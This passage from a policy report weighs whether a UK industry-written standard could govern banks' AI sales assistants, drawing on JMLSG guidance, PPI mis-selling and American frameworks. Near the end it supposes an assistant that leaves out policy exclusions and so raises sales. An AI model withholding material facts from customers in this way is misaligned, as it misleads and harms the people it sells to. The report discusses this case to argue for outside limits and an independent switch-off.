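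A common baseline would also help supervisors. If every bank measured unsuitable sales in the same way, the FCA could see if one bank's rate was five times the average. At present, two banks might both report that their assistants performed "within tolerance" and mean different things by it.

The third argument is speed, which Willem Wellinghoff of Ecommpay stressed when he warned Salivio about "static frameworks". The history of the money laundering guidance partly supports him. The group consulted on changes in June 2026 and had published them by early September, according to A&O Shearman's *JMLSG publishes revisions to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026). That is far quicker than the EU has been with the AI Act. But some of the changes reflected new regulations, so the group had to wait for the law before making them.

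Official approval can take much longer. In May 2025, Comsure's *HM Treasury has now formally approved the outstanding JMLSG Guidance* (2025) reported that the Treasury had approved a batch of changes, including one on electronic identity checks that had been ready since July 2023. Firms could use the text in the meantime, but for nearly two years it lacked the legal status that makes the JMLSG approach attractive. An AI supplier might replace its model several times in that period.

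### Objections to letting firms write it

Money laundering is a favourable case for industry guidance. The criminal is an outsider whom the bank and the police both have reasons to catch, even though the bank can profit from the criminal's deposits. With mis-selling, the bank itself may be at fault, and a strict test could reduce its sales. If banks decide what rate of unsuitable sales should trigger a shutdown, they have a reason to set it high.

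Regulators could limit this by approving the thresholds, and consumer groups could help write the tests. Citizens Advice knew that customers had been sold PPI they could never claim on long before most lenders admitted the problem. A drafting group made up only of trade associations, like the JMLSG, would have no member whose job was to raise such cases.

#### Box-ticking

The JMLSG tells firms not to apply its guidance "unthinkingly, as a checklist". That is sound advice, but a long list of controls makes it hard to follow. A bank can collect hundreds of documents showing that it has policies, owners and training records without asking any customers whether the policies were useful. Leung describes "training theater", in which almost all staff complete the course but nobody knows how to report a faulty model.

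The American questionnaire also gives firms a reason to play down their use of AI. In FTI Consulting's example, a mid-sized bank has a customer chatbot and lets its staff use ChatGPT. If the bank puts itself at the "Minimal" stage instead of "Evolving", it avoids 67 control objectives. FTI Consulting recommends choosing the higher stage when in doubt, but a busy manager might prefer the lower one.

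#### The same blind spot everywhere

In the earlier example of ten lenders with the same faulty model, the chance that all ten missed the fault was about 14%. If a shared standard told reviewers to ask whether each customer was self-employed, and they then recognised half of the bad files instead of one in ten, that chance would fall to less than one in 20,000.

A bad standard could make things worse. If the shared checklist left out self-employment and every reviewer relied on it, all ten lenders would miss the fault, however many files they read. Without the standard, one of them might have included self-employment in its own checklist. Certifying a supplier's model carries the same risk, because an assessor's mistake would affect every firm that relied on the certificate.

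The Cyber Risk Institute, which publishes the American framework, recognises part of this problem. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to the Financial Stability Board, argues that good practice inside each firm may not be enough when many firms depend on similar models. It suggests that firms keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and software behind each system. Banks could then quickly check whether a fault found in a shared model affected them.

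The standard could also specify what banks must find out and let them choose how. For example, it might require every bank to check whether a random sample of customers could claim on their policies, but let each bank design its own interviews. Ten teams would then be less likely to all overlook the same problem, and the FCA could still compare their results. The near-miss repository could supply new cases for all the banks' tests.

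#### Who profits from complexity

Compliance vendors, including Zango, gain from a long and complicated standard. The American framework has already created a market for compliance products and services. KPMG helped write the framework and now offers to assess firms against it. SailPoint's *The financial CISO's playbook for AI governance* promotes the company's identity security software as a foundation for implementing parts of the framework. It also refers to the framework's "stringent requirements", although the framework is voluntary.

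Selling help that firms need is not improper, and people who know enough to draft a standard often work for companies that sell it. But somebody in the drafting group should be responsible for removing controls that aren't worth their cost. Neither KPMG nor FTI Consulting offers evidence that firms which adopt the American framework harm fewer customers, though the framework is less than a year old and that evidence may come later.

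### Would a standard have stopped PPI?

While PPI was spreading, a self-regulatory body called the General Insurance Standards Council set written standards for its members' sales of general insurance, including PPI. It did so from 2000 until the FSA took over in January 2005. Lenders still sold policies to people who could not claim on them. This is discouraging for the sixth premise, because the council's code, though not designed for AI, is the closest thing to a historical test of it.

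A tougher standard might have worked if it had required insurers to publish the share of premiums they paid out in claims, and lenders to stop selling any product that paid out less than 40%. PPI paid out only 14%, so lenders would have had to cut their prices drastically or withdraw the policies, whatever their salespeople told customers. But the same lenders would have had to agree to the rule, and they seem unlikely to have volunteered to give up such a profitable product.

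An industry standard would help more with errors that earn the bank nothing, such as the out-of-date travel policy. In that case, the bank lacks a list of its systems, a test that would expose the mistake and a named person who can switch the assistant off. Practitioners know how to supply all three, and their competitors have little reason to object.

If an assistant left out exclusions and sold more as a result, the department running it would see sales rise, and its managers might earn larger bonuses. The standard would therefore need limits that the bank could not set for itself, results that outsiders could see, and someone with the power to switch the assistant off whose pay did not depend on its sales. The FCA could make these a condition of endorsing an industry text. If it endorsed whatever the trade associations sent, the standard would be weakest against the kind of mis-selling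 that made PPI so expensive.
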